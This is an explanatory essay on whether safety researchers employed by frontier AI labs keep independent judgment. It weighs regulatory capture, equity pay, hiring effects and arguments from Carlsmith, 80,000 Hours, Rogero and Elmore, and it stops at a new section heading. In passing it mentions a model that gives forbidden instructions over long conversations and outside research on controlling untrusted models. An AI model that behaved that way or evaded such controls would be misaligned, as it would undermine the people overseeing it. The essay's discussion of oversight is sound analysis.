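# Safety researchers employed by commercial AI labs: commitment, pay and independent judgment

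## Who the safety staff are and what capture would mean

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They sell these models and also employ many of the people who study how the models could do harm. These safety staff work to find, measure or reduce the dangers of their own company's AI, and many took the job because they worry about those dangers. The public has a stake in whether they keep their own judgment after joining, because much of what it learns about a new model's risks comes from documents they draft.

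Suppose a researcher testing a model due for release next week finds that, over a long enough conversation, the model gives instructions it should refuse. This may be a real flaw or a quirk of the test, and finding out will take more computing time, which the employer allocates. The employer also pays the researcher's salary and decides whether the finding can be published. It has promised the researcher shares too, which usually vest (become the employee's own) over several years, and someone who leaves early normally loses the unvested part. All this can influence the researcher even if nobody makes a threat. Independent judgment here means reaching the conclusion the researcher would reach if the employer had no stake in it.

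### What safety staff do and who decides on release

Some safety staff test models before release. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the person hired would work out how a model might cause serious harm, test whether it has the abilities needed to cause it, set the thresholds at which a risk counts as serious, and determine when a model needs more safeguards or limits on its release. Other staff do alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems follow human intent reliably. Still others work on models already in public use. OpenAI (2025) described teams that write its usage policies, monitor how people use the models and how the models behave, act against violations, and pass what they learn to colleagues working on earlier stages. Labs also need people to write their internal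 safety rules and to deal with governments.

The number of people who do this work is uncertain. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight, but this was an outsider's rough estimate. Any count also depends on whether it includes people such as an engineer who spends one day a week on safety tests.

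OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own safety leaders, turns test results into advice. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews whether a model's safeguards are good enough and can recommend release, further testing or stronger protection. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group's leadership rotates, with one-year terms. In *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a company spokesperson described this as a balance between continuity and fresh perspectives. A chair who will soon hand over the post may also find it harder to resist pressure from an executive.

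In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, and the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Safety researchers who sit close to the people designing a model may catch problems earlier, but the executive who hears about a flaw is now also responsible for getting the research done. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team that same month, but the company replied that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

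Anthropic has published its procedure in more detail. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, in-house experts assess the dangers of its models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues then check the draft for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on what the company will develop and release.

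The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust sit above them. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The board and the trust normally learn of a decision on a Risk Report after the two executives have made it. The two executives need their approval first only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that the company's models add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose.

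So in both companies, safety staff mostly supply evidence and advice, and the people who decide also run the business. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a partial exception, an employee with safety duties who shares in the final decision.

### Mission, motivation and capture

A mission-motivated worker values what the work achieves for others, apart from the pay. Intrinsic motivation is the wish to do a task because the task itself is interesting or satisfying. Many researchers presumably have both, but it is possible to have one without the other. Someone who came to prevent a disaster has a reason to care what the company does with the findings, whereas someone who simply enjoys working out what goes on inside a neural network may be happy wherever the best models are.

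Capture happens when people meant to check an organisation come to serve its interests, knowingly or not. The idea comes from the study of government regulators. The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. As evidence, he compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. He found that limits were looser where farms had many trucks, where roads were good, and where the average railway haul was long, since trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so could replace the train between them.

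Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. He also overstated his claim. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses, with the famous sentence about acquired regulation as the main example. His evidence is also of limited use for studying lab staff, because truck weight limits can show whose interests a rule served but not what any official sincerely believed.

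Belief was the subject of the legal scholar James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. American bank regulators had loosened one rule after another in the years before 2007, often with plausible arguments that this served the public. Kwak's suggestion was that the banks had an influence on them beyond material reward and beyond the merits of the argument. He called it cultural capture, because it works through shared and mostly unstated ways of seeing the world, and he described three channels:

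- Identity: officials more readily adopt the positions of people they regard as their own group.
- Status: they more readily adopt the positions of people they look up to, whether for money, intellect or social standing.
- Relationships: they more readily adopt the positions of people in their social networks.

Kwak illustrates the first of these with an anecdote. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive there introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person answered, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the institution's existing government regulator.

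Experiments give these channels some support, but in settings far removed from regulation. In one study that Kwak cites, people in a bargaining game offered more money to players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. This does not show that status changed a banking rule, and Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. He repeated the concession in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), where he wrote that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them.

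Applying the idea of capture to lab employees rather than regulators takes some care. Kwak noted that identity can also work against an industry. People who seek jobs at an environmental agency probably arrive with strong views about protecting the environment, and their self-image keeps them committed to it. A mission-motivated safety researcher resembles these recruits but is far closer to the industry than any bank examiner, because the people building the model are colleagues and the company's success raises the value of the researcher's own shares. The book containing Kwak's chapter defined capture as the result of an industry's own intent and action. That definition is too narrow for a lab, where a tester's views could drift without anyone planning it. Agreement with the employer is also not in itself a sign of capture, because the employer is sometimes right.

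### Selection, judgment, speech and effect

Arguments about whether labs capture their safety staff tend to conflate four questions that need different kinds of evidence: who gets hired and stays (selection), what those people conclude (judgment), what they say (speech), and what difference it makes (effect).

Selection can change a team's outlook even if no one changes their mind. Suppose five of the ten researchers on a team think the company is moving too fast. If three of the five resign and the company replaces them with people who are comfortable with the pace, the share of worried researchers drops from a half to a fifth. Surveys of current staff before and after would show the same drop if the company had instead persuaded three of the worried researchers that the pace was fine. Distinguishing selection from persuasion requires following the same people over time, including those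 who left and, ideally, those who turned down an offer.

A researcher's judgment fails if they dismiss a troubling test result as a quirk but would have taken the same result seriously in a rival's model. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence, usually without noticing, in favour of the conclusion that suits one's interest. Asking researchers whether they are doing this is of little use, because they believe their own answers. It is better to run experiments that give people identical facts and vary only who is paying them. Another option is to have insiders and outsiders assess the same test results separately and check whether the insiders' verdicts favour the company.

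Another researcher might be quite sure that the flaw is real and still write nothing down. This is self-censorship, which means withholding a concern because of the expected consequences. Contracts can make speaking up riskier. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, and a departing employee who has signed one may have to keep quiet about safety too. Anthropic has promised not to let such agreements stop anyone from raising safety concerns, and it lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously. Dismissals can also make speaking up riskier. ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers said they were fired for putting safety before corporate interests.

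Silence from safety staff is hard to interpret, because both contented and frightened people stay quiet. Outsiders can learn more by comparing what staff say under their own names with what they say anonymously, or after they have left and their shares are safe.

Effect is about what happens to the model. Even if our researcher's warning is sound and plainly stated, OpenAI's own rules leave its leadership free to release on schedule. Judging effect requires a record of how often the advisers asked for a delay or a stronger safeguard, how often the executives agreed, and what they changed. Outsiders see only part of such a record. Anthropic, for instance, publishes its Risk Reports with some redactions, while its policy sends the internal criticism of them to the executives, the board and the trust. A release on schedule does not prove that the staff had no influence, because they may already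 have won a new safeguard.

A person can do badly on one of these counts and well on the others. Someone whose judgment has drifted may speak with complete candour, which will make the mistaken verdict more convincing. Someone too timid to object in a meeting may quietly fix the flaw before release and do more good than a memo would have. So a brave public letter is weak evidence that its signatories' colleagues judge independently, and a release that went ahead over objections is weak evidence that anyone's judgment was distorted.

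The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways that members of a declining organisation can respond. They can object from within, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Voice is only as valuable as the effect it has. Exit can also communicate an objection, especially when the person explains their reasons in public, but it leaves the lab without one of the people most likely to object next time.

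## The view that committed insiders keep their judgment and improve the lab

Some people who think AI could end in catastrophe take jobs at the companies building it, and a few have publicly explained why. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given one of the fullest explanations. He spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, where he wrote about how advanced AI systems might seek power. In November 2025, he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave.

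Carlsmith puts the chance that the technology AI labs are building destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He also thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would forbid every company, including Anthropic, from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) given what is known now. He took the job because it might be the best way for him to help in the world as it is, though he said he was not sure of that.

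80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, is about as hesitant in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Its verdict, revised in August 2024, is "it's complicated". It considers some jobs at frontier labs among the best for reducing the risk from AI, and others possibly very harmful. It also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president. Carlsmith used to work for Coefficient Giving too. Two of the main statements of this view therefore come from a fairly small circle with personal links to one of the labs, which is a reason to examine the argument itself closely.

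### The argument in six steps

The reasons that supporters give can be arranged like this:

1. The most capable models are inside the labs.
2. Researchers have to develop and test safety methods on those models.
3. The labs will fill their safety jobs whether or not any particular person applies.
4. People who care about the danger do these jobs better than people who do not.
5. Their skills are scarce, so they can bargain with the employer and can afford to leave.
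6. Their presence therefore lowers the risk.

The best models are inside the labs. 80,000 Hours adds that staff get more computing power, better equipment for experiments, more information and stronger collaborators. Those who write a lab's safety procedures can talk to the people who will have to follow them.

Whether safety methods have to be built inside a lab depends on the job. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that tries to work out what is happening inside AI models, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the argument he found most convincing was that people are probably safer if they understand a dangerous thing than if they do not. Outsiders can hardly study a model this way if the company keeps it to itself, but they can still invent useful methods. Wiblin, who interviewed Rohin Shah, the head of AGI safety at Google DeepMind, reports that Shah singled out work by the outside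 group Redwood Research on how to keep untrusted models under control. Shah also said that his own team's main difficulty was now getting obviously useful measures adopted inside a complicated organisation, rather than finding the ideal approach. This is perhaps a better argument for having insiders than the need for access, because outsiders cannot put the methods they publish into use at a lab.

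In a forum discussion of Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), one commenter predicted that if a worried researcher turns down a lab job, someone less skilled and less motivated by safety will take it. The commenter added that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so a worried researcher who is persuasive can change what everyone else thinks.

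80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning when people use it to excuse harmful work. A lab that offers someone a job presumably expects that person to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent. If so, each recruit adds to what the lab gets done. A safety researcher adds safety work that would not otherwise have happened, and by the same reasoning an engineer hired to build stronger models speeds up their development.

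Ellen himself thought that treating the choice as one person's decision can leave too much out. He thought that safety teams help labs to recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the labs, he argued, a whole community would withdraw its endorsement at once. A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied that they disagreed about the harm, and that a lab could be the best career step for some readers even in non-safety roles. The stricter 2024 revision of its advice tells readers to avoid most non-safety roles unless they trust the company's leadership a great deal. Ellen has a point about scale. One person who declines an offer changes who fills one job, but several hundred who decline together might damage a lab's hiring and reputation. It is therefore much safer for an individual to assume that someone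 else will take the job than it is for an adviser with thousands of readers.

The claim that people who care about the danger do the work better is a judgment, and 80,000 Hours makes a narrower one than the commenter did. It thinks the people who do the most good at a lab understand the risks very well, question the effects of their own work, and are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure, so on its view caring is not enough. Candidates are also poor judges of whether they fit this description, since few people think they are easily swayed.

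There is better evidence that safety researchers can leave. According to Fortune (2026), 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. This figure is not specific to safety staff, and it suggests that the easiest exit leads to a competitor. Moving to a competitor can punish a careless employer but does little to slow the industry. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* describes a case of bargaining from within, in which OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and the company responded with clarifications and commitments. This shows some influence over lobbying, which is easier for a company to change than a release date.

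This bargaining power is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the lab will fill the job anyway, because a researcher who is easily replaced has nothing to bargain with. Supporters have to assume that the lab could find a replacement, but only a noticeably worse one. 80,000 Hours warns lab staff that their influence "may disappear soon". The automation of AI research could cause this, since it would presumably make human researchers less scarce, and the leading companies think it may be close.

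Judging whether insiders lower the risk requires weighing the good they do against the help they give the company. Carlsmith says that, to a first approximation, new employees should expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, so the typical recruit to a harmful institution does harm. He thinks particular people can be exceptions, and names Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic, as likely examples. He also thinks Anthropic does more good than harm on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

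80,000 Hours says the main reason not to work at an AI lab is that it could speed up AI, and concedes that safety research can contribute to this. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This made models easier to control but also more useful, and so arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but says people disagree about which research does. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagines a worse situation, in which only ten people at a careless company are really worried about catastrophe.

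### What supporters concede about money, colleagues and status

This view assumes that people stay as worried and clear-headed after joining a lab as they were before. Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours both admit that this assumption might be wrong.

Carlsmith mentions the danger that employees will come to rely on a particular salary, and that holding shares will make them less willing to push for anything that would hurt sales. When a reader asked why he would take shares at all, he said he wanted the money partly to donate and partly for his own security and his family, and that he might give the shares up later. Another Anthropic employee said they hardly thought about the value of their shares when they argued internally for costly measures. A reader pointed out that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee thought other pressures were much stronger anyway, such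 as the views of the people around them, a stable and prestigious job, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge.

Carlsmith expects a company to be something of an echo chamber, and he thinks people generally absorb the views of those around them. He also worries that, with so many safety researchers at Anthropic, they may fall into groupthink or hesitate to criticise the company. He joined anyway, and accepted that he was adding to the problem.

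He would not promise that his opinions would never move towards his new colleagues', because they might turn out to be right. This is reasonable, but he still has to tell whether an argument has persuaded him or the company has worn him down. Before joining, he had published many of his core views on AI, and in the essay he said he worried more than the typical Anthropic leader or employee about AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Unlike most recruits, he has left a record that outsiders can compare with what he writes later.

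Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that staff may change their minds simply because of the people around them. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, because the leading labs are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. It advises applicants not to rely on what employees say about their own lab because, although most are honest, the hiring process selects people who believe in the company's decisions. It also says that high pay, which often rewards those who stay longer, leads some people to remain after they think they should have left.

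Carlsmith's most damaging concession is that he distrusts any account of Anthropic's benefits that relies on the company doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. An insider might keep perfect judgment and still be unable to make the company drop out.

### The safeguards they propose

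Carlsmith's financial safeguard is to live so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic and could afford for its shares to lose their value. He also plans to stay in touch with people who hold a range of views on AI. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice, and warns readers against having only friends whose incomes depend on the company. It also tells them to notice when a manager changes their role, in case a job that began as safety work turns into something else.

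Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed on terms for his public writing. The company must approve anything specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated. If he cannot do roughly the writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He posted a talk in December 2025 and a long essay in January 2026, which are good early signs. But both were about how to build safe AI, which an employer has little reason to discourage, so they test the terms less than criticism of an Anthropic decision would.

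The most demanding safeguard is for researchers to write down in advance what would make them quit. One Anthropic employee wrote down some conditions before joining, added others later when topics such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the Responsible Scaling Policy came up, and has published a sample. The conditions included the abolition of the Trust without a good replacement, a severe or wilful violation of the policy, and a loss of trust in the leadership's integrity. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay.

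Such conditions for leaving vary in how well they bind. Anyone can see whether the trust still exists, but the leaders' integrity is a matter of opinion, and an employee whose judgment has drifted may go on trusting them for too long. A condition based on violations of the safety policy has a loophole, because a company can change the policy first. Carlsmith himself notes that a lab can do this while following its own amendment procedure. His own conditions are also loose. He says he will leave if he concludes that the job was a mistake, but the job might affect his judgment about that.

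The blogger lovkush, who admits to remembering the conversation poorly, described suggesting to an Anthropic researcher at a party in 2026 that lab staff publicly state the conditions under which they would quit. The researcher, who worked on making models more capable, reasonably objected that people would just copy and paste a standard statement with no consequences. Lovkush then suggested that staff declare every six months that they have weighed the risks and benefits and decided to stay or leave. Staff could copy that declaration too, but it would at least prompt them to make the decision again, whereas someone with a list of conditions can forget about it until something dramatic happens.

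### What we should expect to see if the view is right

If committed insiders keep their judgment, some of them should disagree with their employers in public while still employed. In July 2026, more than 1,200 lab employees signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter is weak evidence of independence because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quoted OpenAI's chief executive as saying that the company had helped shape the wording. Two serving Anthropic employees provided stronger evidence in September 2026 when they publicly agreed with a colleague's alarmed resignation post, as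 Fortune (2026) reported.

If this view is right, safety staff should also publish results that their employers would prefer to keep quiet. Findings count as evidence of independent judgment only if they harm the company, for example by delaying a release, losing it a customer or showing that a safeguard it had advertised does not work. Alarming findings alone are not enough, because sceptics suspect that labs talk up the dangers of AI to make their products seem powerful.

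Finally, if this view is right, people should resign when the company crosses a limit they care about, even at some cost to themselves. Jacob Coxon, who wrote the resignation post, left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Alex Turner, who writes as turntrout, resigned from Google DeepMind because, he said, Google had broken a founding promise by selling AI to the military without restrictions. Resignations like these show that some people can leave, but reveal little about the judgment of those who stay. A better test would be what employees do when the company plainly meets a clear quitting condition they have published. If several stayed, each with a new explanation of why the condition did not apply, the view would be hard to maintain.

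## The view that the job changes the people who take it

Some critics of the labs would expect people to stay, each with a good reason. In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, Joe Rogero (2025) writes that several promising software engineers have asked him whether to take such a job, and that he always says no. He objects that most safety work at a lab "enables or excuses continued scaling", meaning the building of ever more powerful models, and leaves the hard problems unsolved, though he does not expect a lab to force its safety researchers to build stronger models. He also thinks the pressure to keep advancing can distort everything that employees think, do and say. He judges a lab by whether its people can notice that their efforts are failing and stop. He thinks every major lab fails this test, and that anyone who joins one probably will too.

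Holly Elmore, who gave up a job to campaign for a pause in AI development, goes further. In 2016, Elmore favoured placing safety-minded people at OpenAI, because the companies were then small enough for a few recruits to affect their culture. By 2025, when Elmore wrote *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, the labs had a valuable product and were racing each other. Elmore argued that one recruit to a company of a thousand would change nothing, and that the influence "goes entirely the other way".

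Both writers say more about the result than about how it happens. The claim is convincing only if the job could change someone honest and well-meaning, and critics have suggested several ways it might.

### Hiring and leaving

Selection starts before the interview. A researcher who believes nobody should build these models will probably not apply, while one who thinks a careful company should stay at the front of the field will apply and do well at interview, because the company's plan makes sense to them. This can happen even when the interviewers are honest and are looking for someone who will be good at the job. Some critics think this selection matters more than any change in people's views after they join.

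The filter lets some doubters through, including Carlsmith. To show that the filter has little effect, a study would have to find that people who accepted a lab's offer had earlier held much the same views of its strategy as equally qualified people who declined.

Departures can have the same effect as hiring. Rogero says that many of the safety-focused people at OpenAI left, some to avoid bias and some because they lacked support. Each departure leaves the remaining doubters with fewer allies, and so with more reason to go. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024 and joined Anthropic, and John Schulman later made the same move, as Fortune (2024) reported. Schulman said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and was confident that OpenAI would thrive without him, so he was not clearly a doubter. Moves like these may also concentrate worried researchers at one company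 without reducing their number in the industry. An anonymous annual survey could test whether doubters leave first by checking whether the people who left had been more worried than those who stayed.

### Colleagues and shares

Suppose a new safety researcher hears a colleague say that a rival will release a similar model within months anyway. The first time, the researcher asks for evidence. After hearing it in fifty meetings, the researcher takes it for granted and thinks only about which safeguards can be ready by then. Nobody has lied or applied pressure. The change feels like learning to the researcher, and some of it is, because colleagues do know things that outsiders do not.

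Ellen gives four reasons for thinking that safety research at labs does net harm, and one is that the job changes the people who take it. He argues that working long hours for a profit-seeking company, among people on similar pay, is "bad for maintaining bearings". His example is a safety researcher who offered to read his outline of why advanced AI may be impossible to control, asked for a reminder, and then never replied. This is weak evidence, because busy people in any job leave things unread.

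Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years, finally as its senior adviser on readiness for AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities). In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), he said he was leaving partly because he wanted to be less biased. He wrote that it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation when you work closely with its people every day. He had tried to be, but was sure some bias remained.

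The same post also contains evidence against the critics. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, which is not something a company would usually advertise, though he believed OpenAI's leadership would agree. He also said that most people who could work at OpenAI should do so. The post alone doesn't show whether this advice reflects the bias he admitted to or the considered opinion of someone who knew the place well.

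A commenter on Elmore's post suspected that almost everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them. This cannot be true of everyone, because the total influence people exert equals the total they receive. That gives recruits who plan to change a lab's culture a reason for caution, but it does not prove them wrong, since a few persuasive people could exert far more influence than they receive while most of their colleagues exert slightly less. If the rest of a lab's staff moved towards the safety team's views over several years, and the safety team's views did not change, that would count against the idea that daily contact erodes safety researchers' views.

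Shares affect judgment differently, because some conclusions would cost the researcher money. If test results begin to suggest that the company should abandon its best model, a researcher with most of their savings in company shares may feel, without ever thinking about the money, that such a drastic step calls for one more test, although they would not have asked for one more before a release. Pledging the shares to charity does not remove the problem, because abandoning the model would then take money from the charity, which a committed person may find harder to accept than a personal loss. Researchers could test for this effect by comparing the verdicts of staff who do the same job but have large shareholdings with those of staff who have small ones or none. If the verdicts matched, shares would matter less than critics think.

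A rough calculation shows that ordinary pay raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a researcher believes there is a 5% chance that their work will lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by five percentage points. The expected reduction is a quarter of a percentage point (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). Economists estimate, from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, that a person values their own life at roughly $6.5 million. On that basis, the work is worth about $16,250 to the researcher personally. A researcher who does it for five years on a doctoral stipend of $35,000, instead of earning an engineer's salary of $123,000, gives up $440,000 in pay.

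Someone who gave equal weight to all eight billion people would find the sacrifice trivial, but few people care about strangers that much. Most therefore have a reason to want work that pays as well as engineering and feels like preventing harm. The line between making a model safer and making it more useful is blurred enough for people to persuade themselves that they have found such work. For example, research into using AI systems to supervise other AI systems can count as safety work, but Rogero objects that it relies on building systems at least as able as human researchers. The inputs to the calculation are guesses, and a well-paid safety job at a lab removes much of the sacrifice, which also makes the job very attractive to anyone with mixed motives.

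### The wish to stay useful

Commitment itself can keep people quiet. James Thomson worked on East Asia at the US State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he tried to explain why so many able officials who doubted the war had failed to stop it. Part of his answer was what he called the "effectiveness" trap, in which an official gives way on today's issue to get a hearing on a more important one later. Resigning would mean losing even a small chance to prevent something bad, so the official stays and gives way again.

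A safety researcher at a lab could make concessions on each release to save their influence for a more dangerous model. Each concession may be sensible, but the time to use that influence may never come, because the next model will always be more dangerous than the current one. A committed researcher also has a reason to stay that an indifferent one lacks, since they believe a replacement would do worse, and they can excuse a good deal on that ground. Rogero sees the same problem for anyone who takes a lab job planning to become a whistleblower, an insider who reports danger to someone able to act on it. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance and may save it until too late.

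Thomson also described how the administration made its dissenters feel at home. Once George Ball, the undersecretary of state, began to express doubts, colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time. Afterward he presumably felt he had fought for what was right, and they felt they had heard the other side, but the escalation continued. Thomson admitted he enjoyed it when his superior called him his "favorite dove". The White House also used doubters to answer critics of the war, because they were good at it. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title. A lab that sends its most worried employees to explain its safety policy could benefit in the same way.

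This is one participant's account of a government at war, and Thomson concedes that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent. Thomson's own doubts also survived his years in government, so the trap seems to have affected what officials said more than what they believed. But it affected beliefs too. He admits to wishful thinking, including the recurring hope that peace talks were six months away, which must have made it easier to stay. The trap would look less serious at the labs if safety staff who gave way on small matters regularly risked their positions over large ones.

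### Critics outside the labs

Elmore thinks the worst damage is to people's willingness to speak out about the dangers of AI. Some have signed confidentiality agreements. Others hope a lab will hire them, want to cooperate with people who work there, or defer to friends who think well of the labs. Someone drafting a critical post may delete the harshest sentence because a hiring manager could read it in two years, and may sincerely decide that it was unfair.

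Replying to Elmore, Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted that people in these circles could become corrupted but had not found it inevitable. His impression was that the pressure is stronger among people who want jobs in AI policy. He also pointed out that this is a reason for some people, but not everyone, to keep their distance from the labs. Comparing critics who later applied to labs with critics who never did could help show whether the hope of a job softens criticism. If the applicants had been just as harsh in the years before applying, that hope would not explain much.

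Donations may influence critics as well. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and many employees also plan to give. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, will strongly influence where the employees' money goes, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). The movement treats AI safety as a leading cause, so some of this money will probably reach organisations that evaluate Anthropic or argue for limits on it.

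Donors can influence the groups they fund without giving instructions. Anthropic employees will naturally support work that seems sensible to them, which may well include groups that test models but is less likely to include groups that want the company to stop. Critics argue that a group loses independence once it can't afford to publish findings that threaten its donors, even if it never has such findings. Diversifying funding helps only in part. METR, an outside group that tests models, has several donors but still relies on the labs to give it access voluntarily, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

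The argument about donations also includes forecasts, which is unusual in this debate. The forecasts are that by about 2031, money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of the funding of AI safety nonprofits, and that groups that have called for binding limits on frontier AI will have grown more slowly than the rest. The argument fails if most of the funding comes from outside the industry and the groups' findings have led to binding limits on Anthropic. The growth forecast is less informative, because donors with no link to any lab may also find calls for binding limits unpersuasive.

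### Whether evidence could prove the critics wrong

Some versions of the view leave no room for contrary evidence. "If you weren't frogboiled, you would never have selected this path for influence," Elmore writes, meaning that people who choose a lab job in order to influence it have already changed too gradually to notice. Taking the job then becomes proof of capture. Employees' silence is put down to the job, and those who object are dismissed as tame dissenters who make the company look open. Carlsmith was open about the danger when he joined, and Elmore still accused him of selling out, as Elmore's *Read "The moral critic of the AI industry"* recounts. He may have been wrong to join, but if his candour and another person's silence both count as signs of capture, the theory can't be tested and we learn nothing from it about either of them.

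Scholars of regulation have had the same trouble. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, which contains Kwak's chapter, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that people very often misdiagnose capture because they mistake a plausible story for proof. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the commission that regulated the railways, because he expected it to lean further towards the railways' view as it got older. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only that one interested observer predicted it, and the warnings from Rogero and Elmore are predictions too.

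Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- state what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be false
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended the change and acted to bring it about.

The last condition is too narrow for a lab, but the others adapt well. A critic could say in advance what a given set of test results should lead people to conclude, then compare that with what the lab researchers concluded. The critic would also need to know what those researchers thought before they joined, because someone who defends the labs today may have held the same opinion as a student. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part of his own work was distinguishing cultural capture from ordinary ideology.

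Rogero's version of the view does better than Elmore's here, because each of the comparisons above could help to show that it is wrong. He says only that recruits will probably fail his test, and he concedes that some of the safety-conscious people who founded the labs have neither left nor fully given in.

The job could change people and still be worth taking. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, where industry influence makes regulation less useful but still better than none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. A safety team whose judgment has drifted somewhat may still catch flaws that nobody else would look for. To conclude that people should refuse these jobs, critics have to show that the team does more harm than good. Rogero argues that it does, by helping the companies keep scaling. But that argument would be just as strong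 if every safety researcher kept perfect judgment, so it doesn't support the claim that the job corrupts them.

### The interests of outsiders

Critics of the labs have interests too. Rogero works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. Ellen coordinates AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to work on AI safety, and Elmore raises money for the campaign for a pause. Someone who has spent years telling donors and the public that the labs are reckless would find it awkward to say that a lab's safety team was doing well.

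Two commenters on Rogero's post argued about this. One suspected that most people who expect ordinary machine-learning work to make AI safe hold that belief because it lets them take enjoyable, well-paid jobs without guilt. The other had heard the same accusation made against theoretical safety research, which supposedly lets people escape a fiercely competitive field for a pleasant nonprofit job. Both suspicions could be correct, but neither helps show which kind of research works.

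The reply shows that working outside a lab does not make anyone neutral, but it does not show that insiders are unbiased. A lab employee's verdict often relies on test results that only the company holds, so outsiders will struggle to detect a bias in it. Critics mostly argue from public material, which anyone can check. Their incentives are also less often financial. Elmore describes losing a job and the comforts of a community over the campaign for a pause, though someone who has lost that much over a position may find it harder to give up.

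The reply also supports part of the argument it is meant to answer. If funders can influence what outside groups conclude, those groups are likely to become less critical of Anthropic as more of their money comes from its employees.

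## The view that staff stay honest but do not decide

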